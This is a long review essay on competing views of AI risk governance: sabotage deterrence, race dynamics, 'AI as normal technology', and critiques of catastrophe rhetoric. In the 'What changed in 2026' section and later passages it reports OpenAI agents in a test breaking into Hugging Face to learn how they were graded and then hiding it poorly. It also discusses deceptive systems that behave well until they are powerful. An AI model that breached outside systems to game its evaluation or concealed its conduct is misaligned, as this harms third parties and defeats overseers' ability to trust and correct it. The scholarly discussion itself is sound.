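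This proposal gives loss of control a larger role than Aschenbrenner does, because a government would have a reason to stop even a rival with no plans for conquest. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, breaks the argument into steps: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, so it will resort to sabotage, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The essay separates the prediction that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone from the recommendation that both countries advance slowly together while the threat of sabotage continues. Someone could accept the prediction and still think it reckless to rely on that threat.

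Critics doubt that threats of sabotage would work as nuclear threats do. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, stress that a nuclear attack crosses a clear red line. Progress toward superintelligence may come in small steps, and a government would have to decide which of them justified sabotage. It might not even detect the important step, a problem discussed in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers). Satellites can detect a new data center but not a better algorithm running in an old one. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

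Rendall and colleagues question whether a nuclear power would go to war with another over activity that looks harmless, especially while most officials think superintelligence is science fiction. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, since the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat of war would then become believable only very late, when both sides had the least time to think.

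Two of the same scholars had earlier viewed deterrence more favorably. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) prefer it to racing because it slows both sides. But they warn that AI may improve surveillance and computer security, which could make covert sabotage impossible. That would leave only missiles, a situation they call "dangerously unstable".

Replying to such critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, threats of sabotage will come whether or not strategists approve, and the practical task is to make them less likely to end in war. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a peaceful race, but it is less persuasive against the objection about red lines, because a government that is certain to react may still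 react to the wrong thing.

Other RAND researchers would rather make an attack pointless. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience conflicts with deterrence by sabotage. An enemy has less reason to strike a data center that can survive an attack, but the owner can also continue a project that the enemy fears.

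### Why the race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the racers' premises for the sake of argument and try to show that they do not justify a race. The premises are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished.

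The United States could avoid this danger in three ways, but each raises a problem for the argument. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its project, but the buildings, energy use and supply chains would be hard to conceal. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a close race, which would leave no spare time for safety. Espionage makes the problem worse, because the American lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal the research, and Beijing has more reason to use force if they can't. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, states that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

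Their second argument is that a system strong enough to defeat every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. The premise of a decisive lead also makes losing control more likely. Such a lead probably requires a sudden leap in ability, because slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. After a sudden leap, engineers would have very little time to adapt methods that worked on weaker systems. Racing adds pressure to move people and computers away from safety research.

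The third danger is that power could become concentrated at home. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence would make a dictator's rule permanent, and he wants the American government to control it so that no company can seize power. Katzke and Futerman answer that controlling superintelligence would give the few officials in charge an advantage over their fellow citizens and make a coup far easier. A secret, hurried project would also leave voters and Congress little chance to design safeguards.

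Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this. He writes that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous", and his offer to China is partly meant to prevent a desperate attack. But he would make the offer only once American victory was clear, and Beijing might attack before then. Rendall and colleagues add that he assumes Washington could intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses, and that it would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the current Trump administration is concerned about safety.

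### Whether stopping alone would be safer

Supporters of racing can reply that a dangerous race may still be better than stopping alone. Katzke and Futerman give an example. Suppose that American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't, and that they consider Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build it, even though doing so also risks everyone else's survival.

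*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the problem formally. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives as long as both sides can retaliate. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *V* the value of winning, *D* the damage if the strike fails and *I* the loss from striking whatever the outcome. Striking first is better than waiting only if π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* is greater than zero. *V* must therefore exceed (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, a threshold that rises as war becomes more destructive.

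An AGI race has no such second strike. The loser cannot retaliate, and if the winner loses control of its system, the loser suffers too. In the simplest case, the rival is certain to go ahead if you wait and runs the same risk of disaster. Because you face that risk whether you race or wait, the damage drops out of the comparison, and the prize need only be worth more than *I*/π, where π is the chance of keeping control. With an even chance of success, a cost of 1 and damage of 100, a nuclear first strike would require a prize worth more than 102, while a race to AGI would require one worth more than 2. Fear of catastrophe, which helps deter nuclear states from striking first, would hardly slow this race.

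Whether a state should build depends on what its rival would do if it waited, and on what its own project would provoke. In the example with American officials, building looks better because it carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, compared with 20 percent for waiting. If building also brought more than about an 11 percent chance of an equally disastrous war, waiting would be safer. Katzke and Futerman think that both governments would prefer mutual restraint if each could be reasonably confident of the other. The racers' reply succeeds only if the governments cannot have that confidence, which depends on politics as much as technology.

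### Whether the argument creates the rivalry

Some critics think Aschenbrenner is helping to bring about the contest he describes. One critic, using Sears's idea of national securitization, calls his story performative, meaning that governments that believe it will act in ways that make it true. Rendall and colleagues find that the story of a race to superintelligence comes mostly from the United States, and that much of the lobbying comes from its technology industry. They think China does not yet appear to be racing, but may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that the race is on.

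The charge is easy to exaggerate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report in favor of a secure national effort, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essay made the idea mainstream. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended such a program to Congress in November 2024, a few months after the essay appeared, but the timing doesn't prove that the essay influenced it. The US government had restricted exports of advanced chips to China well before the essay. Aschenbrenner says that his main claim about a government project is descriptive, and that the project will come whether people like it or not.

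A student of international relations, writing in early 2025, took a position between the two. The student agreed that treating all AI progress as a threat to the nation could become self-fulfilling, but thought it was probably too late to keep AI out of security politics altogether. Governments could still choose to treat only some things as threats, such as the unrestricted release of very capable models or the use of AI in weapons, and leave most research alone. The student also saw no contradiction between restricting chip exports and working with China on shared rules. On this view, a government can compete with a rival without believing that the nation's survival depends on winning.

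## The view that AI calls for ordinary regulation and resilience

A third group of scholars would keep most AI policy out of emergency politics. They accept that AI can do serious harm, but they expect companies, regulators and courts to deal with it much as they dealt with harm from cars, aircraft and the internet. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the best-known case for this view. Its writers, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also call electricity a normal technology, though it changed almost everything. Because the word "normal" caused some confusion, their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that it "doesn't mean mundane or predictable". They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that will determine its own future.

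### Why institutions would set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion, which people often conflate. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion happens as people and organizations change how they work to use them. Methods can improve suddenly in a laboratory without much changing outside it, because products and habits take longer to develop. Electric power, for example, barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they had redesigned whole buildings around production lines and hired and trained workers differently.

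Even the product stage is slow where mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this process took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads.

This bears on the race between states. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on who builds a system first, whereas *AI as Normal Technology* follows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that a country's power depends heavily on how well it spreads new technology through its economy. A few months' lead in the laboratory would then matter much less. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. The strategists are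 mostly worried about military AI, so the essay doesn't really answer them. Narayanan and Kapoor have since pointed out that slow diffusion is also little protection against misuse, because attackers, unlike businesses, don't have to reorganize production before they can use AI to do harm.

### Control through many ordinary safeguards

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the argument that people will lose control of AI into two steps. In the first, greater capability gives AI systems more power, and in the second, people lose control of the powerful systems. Writers who fear superintelligence tend to regard the first step as inevitable, so they concentrate on alignment, hoping that an all-powerful system will at least have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent the first step. They accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely, but they think people can decide how much power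 to give a system.

If a company lets an AI agent pay its bills, the rule of "least privilege", borrowed from computer security, would give the agent access to the invoices but not the payroll. A circuit breaker would stop all payments if the hourly total passed a limit, monitoring software would alert an accountant to anything odd, and the bank could reverse a payment for a day. Auditors would test the system before it started and again every few months. None of these safeguards has to be perfect, and the accountant does not have to approve each payment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that requiring such approval would either lead people to approve payments without checking them or lose out to a faster, less safe alternative.

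They think market forces will drive much of this, since a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth buying, and that regulators should fill the gaps. Their main example is self-driving cars, where Cruise deployed more aggressively than its cautious rival Waymo, lost its license and fell behind. They admit that social media companies did not face the same pressure, because nobody could easily trace a given harm to a given product, and regulators were slow.

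They also dispute the usual nuclear analogy, as do Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They compare accidents with civilian AI to accidents at nuclear power stations, which set off no arms race because the country that ran them carelessly suffered most of the damage. If that is right, each government has its own reason to regulate and hardly needs a treaty. Sears assumed nearly the opposite, that one laboratory's carelessness would endanger everybody. Who is right depends on how far the damage from an accident could spread.

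### What changed in 2026

In slides for a talk on the paper, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan wrote of preparation for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." He was less confident after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into another company, Hugging Face, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how unevenly AI improves, and so how fast it could get good at hacking.

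The admission about precautions damages the original argument most, because that argument relied on companies wanting control for their own commercial reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan now want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how those companies govern themselves. Both measures are still ordinary regulation, but they rely more on the state and less on the market.

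Two months later they and Rishi Bommasani founded a research nonprofit, STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI "transformative" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will limit how quickly it has effects. They chart responses to AI on two axes, one for how seriously people take its potential and one for how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. They say many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics score high only on the first. Like the executives, these critics assume that superintelligence would sweep institutions aside, so they concentrate on slowing it down. Other people see the obstacles clearly but treat existing institutions as fixed.

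The missing quadrant is the position that takes both AI's potential and institutional reform seriously. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years. Enthusiasts overlook this delay, while defenders of existing arrangements point it out but don't consider how to shorten it. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. Their emphasis has changed since 2025, when they treated institutions mainly as a brake. They now also argue that institutions need serious reform.

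Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) also criticize determinism in *The Stories We Govern By*, which compares three manifestos, one each from people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI and people who study its present harms. In their reading, all three movements treat AI's course as largely settled, which makes governments seem to have fewer options than they do. But one text per movement is a small sample, and a warning that includes a plan for stopping the danger isn't wholly fatalistic.

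The revision is greatest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces better AI systems. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor gave it a paragraph, saying that this automation was more likely to happen gradually than in one decisive moment. That November they wrote a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. A note to the statement, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, repeats Narayanan and Kapoor's admission that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. A year later, measuring progress toward it is at the top of STABL's research agenda.

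They have not conceded that it would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They report that in their first trial, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Such a result can go out of date within months, and they plan to repeat the trial with newer models.

### The language of threat and the language of risk

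In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Mónica Ulloa Ruiz and Guillem Bas Graells studied how American institutions talk about AI. They collected twenty-five speech acts, here meaning public texts by speakers with authority or influence, from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press. They tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

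They found two grammars of security. In a grammar of threat, speakers name an enemy, stress urgency and justify exceptional measures. In a grammar of risk, they describe conditions that could lead to harm and ask for precautions. Both differ from normal politics, in which people trade one good off against another. If an AI model had expert knowledge of viruses, a speaker using the grammar of threat would warn that a hostile power was about to exploit it and demand that the government lock it away. A speaker using the grammar of risk would ask developers to test such models, report the results and leave a margin of safety. In normal politics, legislators would weigh the cost of the tests against the model's value to medicine.

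Two official documents show the contrast. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" accounts for 20.3 percent of all codings and "militarization" for 1.6 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the figures are 3.3 and 10.7 percent, and the report refers to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference largely to each body's mandate. They suspect the party in power also matters, but call the evidence inconclusive. Counting codes also can't show whether any audience accepted what it heard.

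Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the 2023 statement on extinction as threat language on behalf of humanity. But they place three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, under the grammar of risk, even though those scientists also warned of existential danger. So a person can fear extinction and still ask for fairly ordinary regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are in much the same position, since they work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks.

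They prefer risk management because talk of threats lets governments bypass normal decision-making, draws money toward strategic interests and keeps up a sense of crisis. Talk of risk doesn't require an enemy, so rival states can share it, and officials can sustain it for decades. Governments could adopt many of the measures they might want without treating AI as an emergency. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and drug and aircraft makers already follow comparable rules.

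The grammar of risk has drawbacks too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that it can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to police themselves. They also concede that a system to register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. People who fear a sudden loss of control often ask for something like that system, so the case for risk management depends on showing that milder measures are enough.

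### Two policies for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan think that milder measures can provide most of the protection needed if governments invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argued this in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who finds AI's economic effects normal so far but its dangers abnormal. They call a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. This definition is broader than the Copenhagen School's, since a ban on releasing certain models could count as extraordinary even if a legislature passed it after a full debate.

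One of their proposals is better screening of synthetic biology orders. An attacker who gets advice from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may have to buy made-to-order DNA from a commercial supplier. A screening rule would require the supplier to compare the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check the customer's identity before shipping. This works equally well against someone who learned the method from a textbook, but it fails if another supplier will ship without checking.

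Governments could also pay for security testing in places that cannot afford it. They could send hospitals, schools and power companies red teams equipped with AI tools, which would attack a system with its owner's consent to find weak points. A small hospital would still need someone to fix the flaws the team found. Governments could also extend bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, beyond the technology industry. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, yet they mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than an intruder does.

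The alternative to resilience is nonproliferation, keeping powerful AI in few hands. Kapoor and Narayanan think this would delay its spread by a few months at most, because AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium and freely downloadable models follow close behind the best closed ones. They would use those months to prepare. But they acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and organizations, while a president can restrict a handful of companies with one order. Resilience therefore depends heavily on the kind of governing that, by their own account, the United States does badly.

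### A danger that gives no second chance

Ordinary regulation usually improves in response to disasters. In Thompson's summary, a new technology goes through a period of "safety chaos" before adequate rules are in place, as happened in American meatpacking and coal mining. That process doesn't help if the first disaster is a sudden loss of control that nobody can reverse.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such a disaster is unlikely to come without warning, since they expect bad behavior to appear while the harm is still small. They think the incidents of 2026 support this, because the agents involved were far from causing serious damage and were incompetent at hiding what they had done. Organizations also test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before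 putting it in charge of a factory.

A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI tools to detect deception. But the 2026 incidents are weak evidence about whether developers can detect it, because they involved agents that were bad at hiding, and more skilled ones would have left fewer incidents to study.

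The two sides also disagree about how to treat the uncertainty. *AI as Normal Technology* classes catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Its example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects the idea that governments can label a risk speculative and then give it low priority. The asteroid seems a poor comparison because its path stayed the same while astronomers studied it, whereas companies keep building more capable systems while researchers look for evidence.

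People have to build resilience before a disaster, so it does not depend on learning from the final one. A hospital that can run on paper for a week can cope with an attack by an escaped AI system or by ordinary criminals. Restriction could also fail all at once if someone stole a model or found a cheaper way to train one.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a limit to their position. In the joint statement in Asterisk, they agree that AI able to match the best people at virtually everything would not be normal if it arrived within a decade, and that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic. They want audits, reporting rules and whistleblower protection, partly so that outsiders would notice such developments in time for governments to change course. They also cautiously recommend releasing open models to build resilience, but a release is very hard to reverse once people have downloaded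 the files, and they acknowledge that it might make a superintelligent system harder to control. A government worried about an irreversible catastrophe could adopt the rest of their program without releasing open models.

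## The view that warnings of catastrophe are a use of power

Some scholars study the warnings about AI instead of the technology. They ask who gains authority when people talk about AI as a catastrophe, and which political choices people stop discussing. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that executives who warn of extinction while building the systems they warn about make themselves look indispensable, and can then claim more money and deflect democratic oversight.

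One of O'Sullivan's examples is the OpenAI board's attempt to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the board members who had opposed him left. O'Sullivan concludes that companies drop the talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with profit. The episode does show who held power at OpenAI. But if talk of catastrophe serves power both when executives use it and when they ignore it, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory. Academic critics make narrower claims, which a reader can accept or reject separately.

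### Whose values the idea of existential risk contains

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticized the study of existential risk while working in the field, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) call research on human extinction vital but object to the "techno-utopian approach", which they consider by far the most influential in the field. Its proponents combine three beliefs. As transhumanists, they see value in moving beyond human biology, perhaps by becoming digital minds. As total utilitarians, they want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, so they think a world with more happy people is better. As strong longtermists, they think we should sometimes do what is best for the very distant future, even at the expense of people alive today.

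These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. In 2013, Bostrom counted any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as a catastrophe, meaning roughly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is physically feasible. That definition covers both a nuclear war that killed everyone and a billion years in which people lived fairly and sustainably without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would not put these two futures in the same category.

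The beliefs also affect how much people should sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe. Researchers often compare policies by expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save an expected ten billion lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶), more than are alive today. With estimates that include simulated minds in other galaxies, a far smaller reduction would outweigh almost anything else. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can check such probabilities, and that expressing a researcher's intuition as a number makes it look like a measurement.

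Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people share these values is suggestive but limited. In one survey, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90 percent of the 760 who answered were men. Neither survey measured public opinion. Cremer and Kemp have firmer evidence that a few very rich donors pay for much of the research. By December 2021, the foundation Open Philanthropy alone had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI.

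Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view can still be correct, but they think it is dangerous to let one small group use its own values to decide which risks everybody should run. Their objection is a good reason to separate forecasts from moral judgments, which the usual definition of existential risk combines, but it gives no reason to think that loss of control is unlikely.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that many moral traditions give people reasons, such as duties to other generations, to care about existential risk. Cremer and Kemp answer that such duties don't establish strong longtermism. But people can fear extinction from AI without accepting strong longtermism, because extinction would also kill everyone alive. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction. Their argument is stronger against the claim that preventing extinction should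 take priority over preventing nearly every lesser disaster.

### Harm from the response

Cremer and Kemp also worry about what governments might do to prevent a catastrophe. They borrow the idea of response risk from climate science, where researchers now analyze a risk in four parts: the hazard, people's vulnerability to it, their exposure to it, and the response. For AI, the hazard might be a system that its developers cannot shut down. Poorly secured hospitals would be vulnerable to it, and a country that ran its power grid with similar software would be heavily exposed. The response could add further harms, for example if the government used the crisis to read everyone's messages. In a later version of the argument, *Democratising Risk* (2024), they warn that their field could "recommend responses that are net harmful to humanity".

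Cremer and Kemp's main example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019. Bostrom supposed that some future invention might let almost anyone destroy civilization, and asked what could prevent it. His answer included worldwide surveillance. Everyone might wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials who saw something suspicious could send police or drones. It was a thought experiment, but they point out that he published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications. They fear that an aspiring dictator could use the reasoning and ignore the qualifications, though they don't accuse Bostrom of wanting a dictatorship.

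Cremer and Kemp call governments' habit of using emergencies to reassert their authority the "Stomp Reflex". Forty-five days after the September 11 attacks, the United States adopted the Patriot Act, which allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. The threat of sudden nuclear war led the country to give the president alone the power to launch nuclear weapons. They also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers accounted for each disaster's severity. That correlation doesn't prove that the provisions caused the deaths, since badly run governments may both rely on emergency powers and handle disasters poorly.

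None of these cases involves AI, but together they make the worry reasonable. They cannot show that a warning is false or that governments should ignore it. To decide whether a response would do more harm than good, a government still has to estimate the danger. A surveillance law that would be indefensible if the risk were negligible might be worth considering if the risk were large.

Cremer and Kemp do not always prefer mild measures. In 2021 they complained that scholars of existential risk treated AI's progress as unstoppable and rarely asked how to halt it, although the same scholars were willing to restrict dangerous biological research. They argued that states can give up a technology, citing the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon. Since then, some of the people most worried about AI have called for a halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),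 a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, wants a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligence. Governments would need a way to enforce a halt, and a system for monitoring the world's data centers would itself carry a response risk.

To limit that risk, Cremer and Kemp would have citizens deliberate over the proposals and approve them. They expect ordinary people to reject extreme sacrifices for a distant utopia. That seems likely, but elected bodies do not always restrain emergency powers. For example, Congress passed the Patriot Act by large majorities.

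### Who would act in humanity's name

Sears wanted security policy to protect humankind as a whole. In their reply, Hobson and Corry point out that people who claimed to speak for humanity have often left some of it out, for instance by classing colonized peoples as savages. Even when "humanity" includes everyone, the word can hide who creates a danger and who suffers from it. A country with no AI industry would have done little to cause a loss of control, but might be among the least able to cope with one.

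They also worry about governments using emergency powers against distant risks as well as immediate threats. If a model were copying itself onto outside computers, a government might close the laboratory responsible and reopen it once engineers had removed the copies. If officials worried that some model might do so one day, they would have to watch every laboratory and could never be sure it was safe to stop, so the emergency might never end. This worry need not conflict with Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's preference for the language of risk, as long as ordinary law governs the precautions.

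Hobson and Corry have doubts about extending national security to the whole human species because of the idea's history. National security took hold around 1940, above all in the United States, as institutions dedicated to it replaced ministries of war. Officials learned to think in terms of "us" and "them", and to rely on a sovereign who decides when normal rules no longer apply. Since the planet has no sovereign, the strongest states would probably take that role. Hobson and Corry foresee "the practices of a global security elite", and note that liberal states have already justified wars as protecting human life.

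The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five states as nuclear powers, while its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. An AI treaty on the same pattern might let the United States and China keep their most powerful systems while requiring other countries to accept inspections.

Hobson and Corry argue from history and concepts and do not examine any actual AI policy. They present global emergency rule as a danger, not a forecast. Nor do they show that poorer countries would be better off without an agreement. Without one, a few governments and companies will still decide how to develop AI, and the rest of the world will have even less say. Hobson and Corry do not reject the aim of protecting everyone, but they ask whether national security is obsolete or whether people only wish it were.

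### AI as a political concept

Other critics look at how prominent people talk about AI. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, treat AI as a "mobilising" concept, an idea they take from the historian Reinhart Koselleck. People use such a concept to help bring about a future by describing it. Socialism worked this way in the nineteenth century, when millions of people organized around a society that none of them had lived in.

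Garibay-Petersen and colleagues analyzed 31 English-language texts by developers, investors, economists, journalists and other commentators, mostly from the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They classified 13 as enthusiastic about AI, 10 as catastrophist and 5 as critical of both camps; the other 3 presented several views. They looked for recurring themes, compared the technical claims with published research, and asked what each theme implied for democracy.

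They found, first, that writers often equate human and machine intelligence and say that AI affects "humanity" as a whole. This hides the fact that some workers are more likely than others to lose their jobs, and that people in poorer countries do much of the menial work behind AI models. Groups also find it harder to organize around their own grievances when everyone is said to be in the same position.

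The second theme is agency. Writers describe AI as something that may escape its makers' control, which leaves people able only to react. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues borrow an example from the political theorist Lucia Rafanelli, in which a sexist AI system rejects a woman's job application. The woman is subject to the power of the people who wrote the system's code and those who chose to use it, and blaming the system lets them avoid responsibility.

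A third set of assumptions concerns the economy. Enthusiasts treat free competition as the natural way to develop AI, while catastrophists accept regulation but focus it on existential threats and give less attention to AI's effects on workers.

The last theme is time, which is the most important for democracy. Both camps describe AI as accelerating toward a single destination. Altman predicted human-level AI within four or five years, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, within two or three. Parliaments and citizens' assemblies work slowly, so an emergency favors whoever can act at once, often the companies themselves. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues conclude that talk of AI makes the technology a political issue while discouraging people from engaging with it politically.

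The study shows that these themes recur in influential texts, but not that readers accepted them or that any parliament debated less as a result. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a limited set of mostly short texts, which leave out some of the more careful arguments. Much of their technical evidence concerns GPT-4, a model from 2023, and its trouble with arithmetic and unfamiliar programming problems, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

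The point about responsibility does not depend on the technical evidence. People can say that a system did something its makers did not intend and still hold the makers liable. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in 2026, but OpenAI had built the agents and set the test.

The argument about time is weaker. Many people who give short timetables want to slow AI down, and a pause, if it worked, would give parliaments longer to deliberate. A short timetable might also be accurate. In that case citizens would have so little time because of the companies' pace, and ignoring the forecast would not give them more. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues say that they are not recommending inaction. They want citizens to decide together what action to take, rather than leave the decision to people with a stake in the outcome.

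### Shared pictures of the future and the rules they encourage

Scholars use the word "imaginary" for a shared picture of the future that shapes what governments and publics regard as possible or necessary. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that three rival manifestos all treat AI's course as largely settled, and traced how each one's picture of the future leads to a remedy. MIRI expects extinction and asks for the off switch. The investor Marc Andreessen expects abundance and wants governments to leave AI's builders alone. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms, expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities resist, and defends their right to refuse it. The comparison also counts against some critics of catastrophe talk, because Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that DAIR, too, narrows the future to two possibilities.

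They see similar assumptions in law. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk in advance, and Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations for its rules on the largest models. They think both assume that officials can identify the danger before it appears. But they admit they don't know how an imaginary reaches policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or something else. Without that link, a resemblance between a manifesto and a regulation is weak evidence that one influenced the other. Officials may have chosen a computing threshold simply because they could measure it. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, which suggests that an election can affect policy more than an imaginary does.

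A study of weapons diplomacy comes closer to showing a pattern in what governments do. Baldus and Ferl (2026), in *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, compared official documents on military AI and nuclear weapons from the NPT and the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. People in these debates describe such weapons as capable of causing a catastrophe, but also as indispensable to national survival. Baldus and Ferl identify two imaginaries common to both debates, exceptionalism and control. They find that governance increasingly prioritizes managing risks and preventing the spread of weapons over disarmament or preemptive bans. A diplomat who thinks a weapon is terrible but indispensable is unlikely to propose abolishing it and will look for safer ways to keep it.

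This finding does not fit easily with the fear of emergency rule. Cremer and Kemp worry that talk of the apocalypse will justify extreme measures, whereas Baldus and Ferl find such talk accompanied by rather modest measures. Both can happen, since a government might impose harsh controls on its citizens while keeping its own weapons. But critics who say that apocalyptic language increases the power of states need to explain which result to expect, and when.

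Ordinary national interest could also explain the drift away from disarmament. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, reports that the NPT's members failed to agree on a final document in May 2026, as they had at the review conferences of 2015 and 2022. Nuclear powers that refuse to disarm would produce much the same drift whatever future they imagined. Studies of imaginaries are not designed to separate the two causes. Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts (2026), in *Interrogating the imaginary turn*, explain that most scholars of imaginaries ask how a policy became thinkable and do not test whether an imaginary caused it. They add that scholars have mostly relied on official texts and have adopted the term "imaginary" faster than they have clarified it.

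Fear has sometimes helped to restrain states. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* gives the example of nuclear arms control, which won public support partly because people feared a nuclear catastrophe. In *The Apocalypse from Below*, the political theorist Joe Davidson defends some talk of the end of the world, despite considering it dangerous. He writes mainly about climate activists, and thinks such language is most defensible when it comes from the oppressed. The 2023 statement on extinction from AI would be hard to defend by that standard, since the heads of three leading AI companies signed it. But the standard concerns who may fairly use such language to mobilize others. It doesn't establish whether a warning is accurate, since people with little power can also be wrong about the future.

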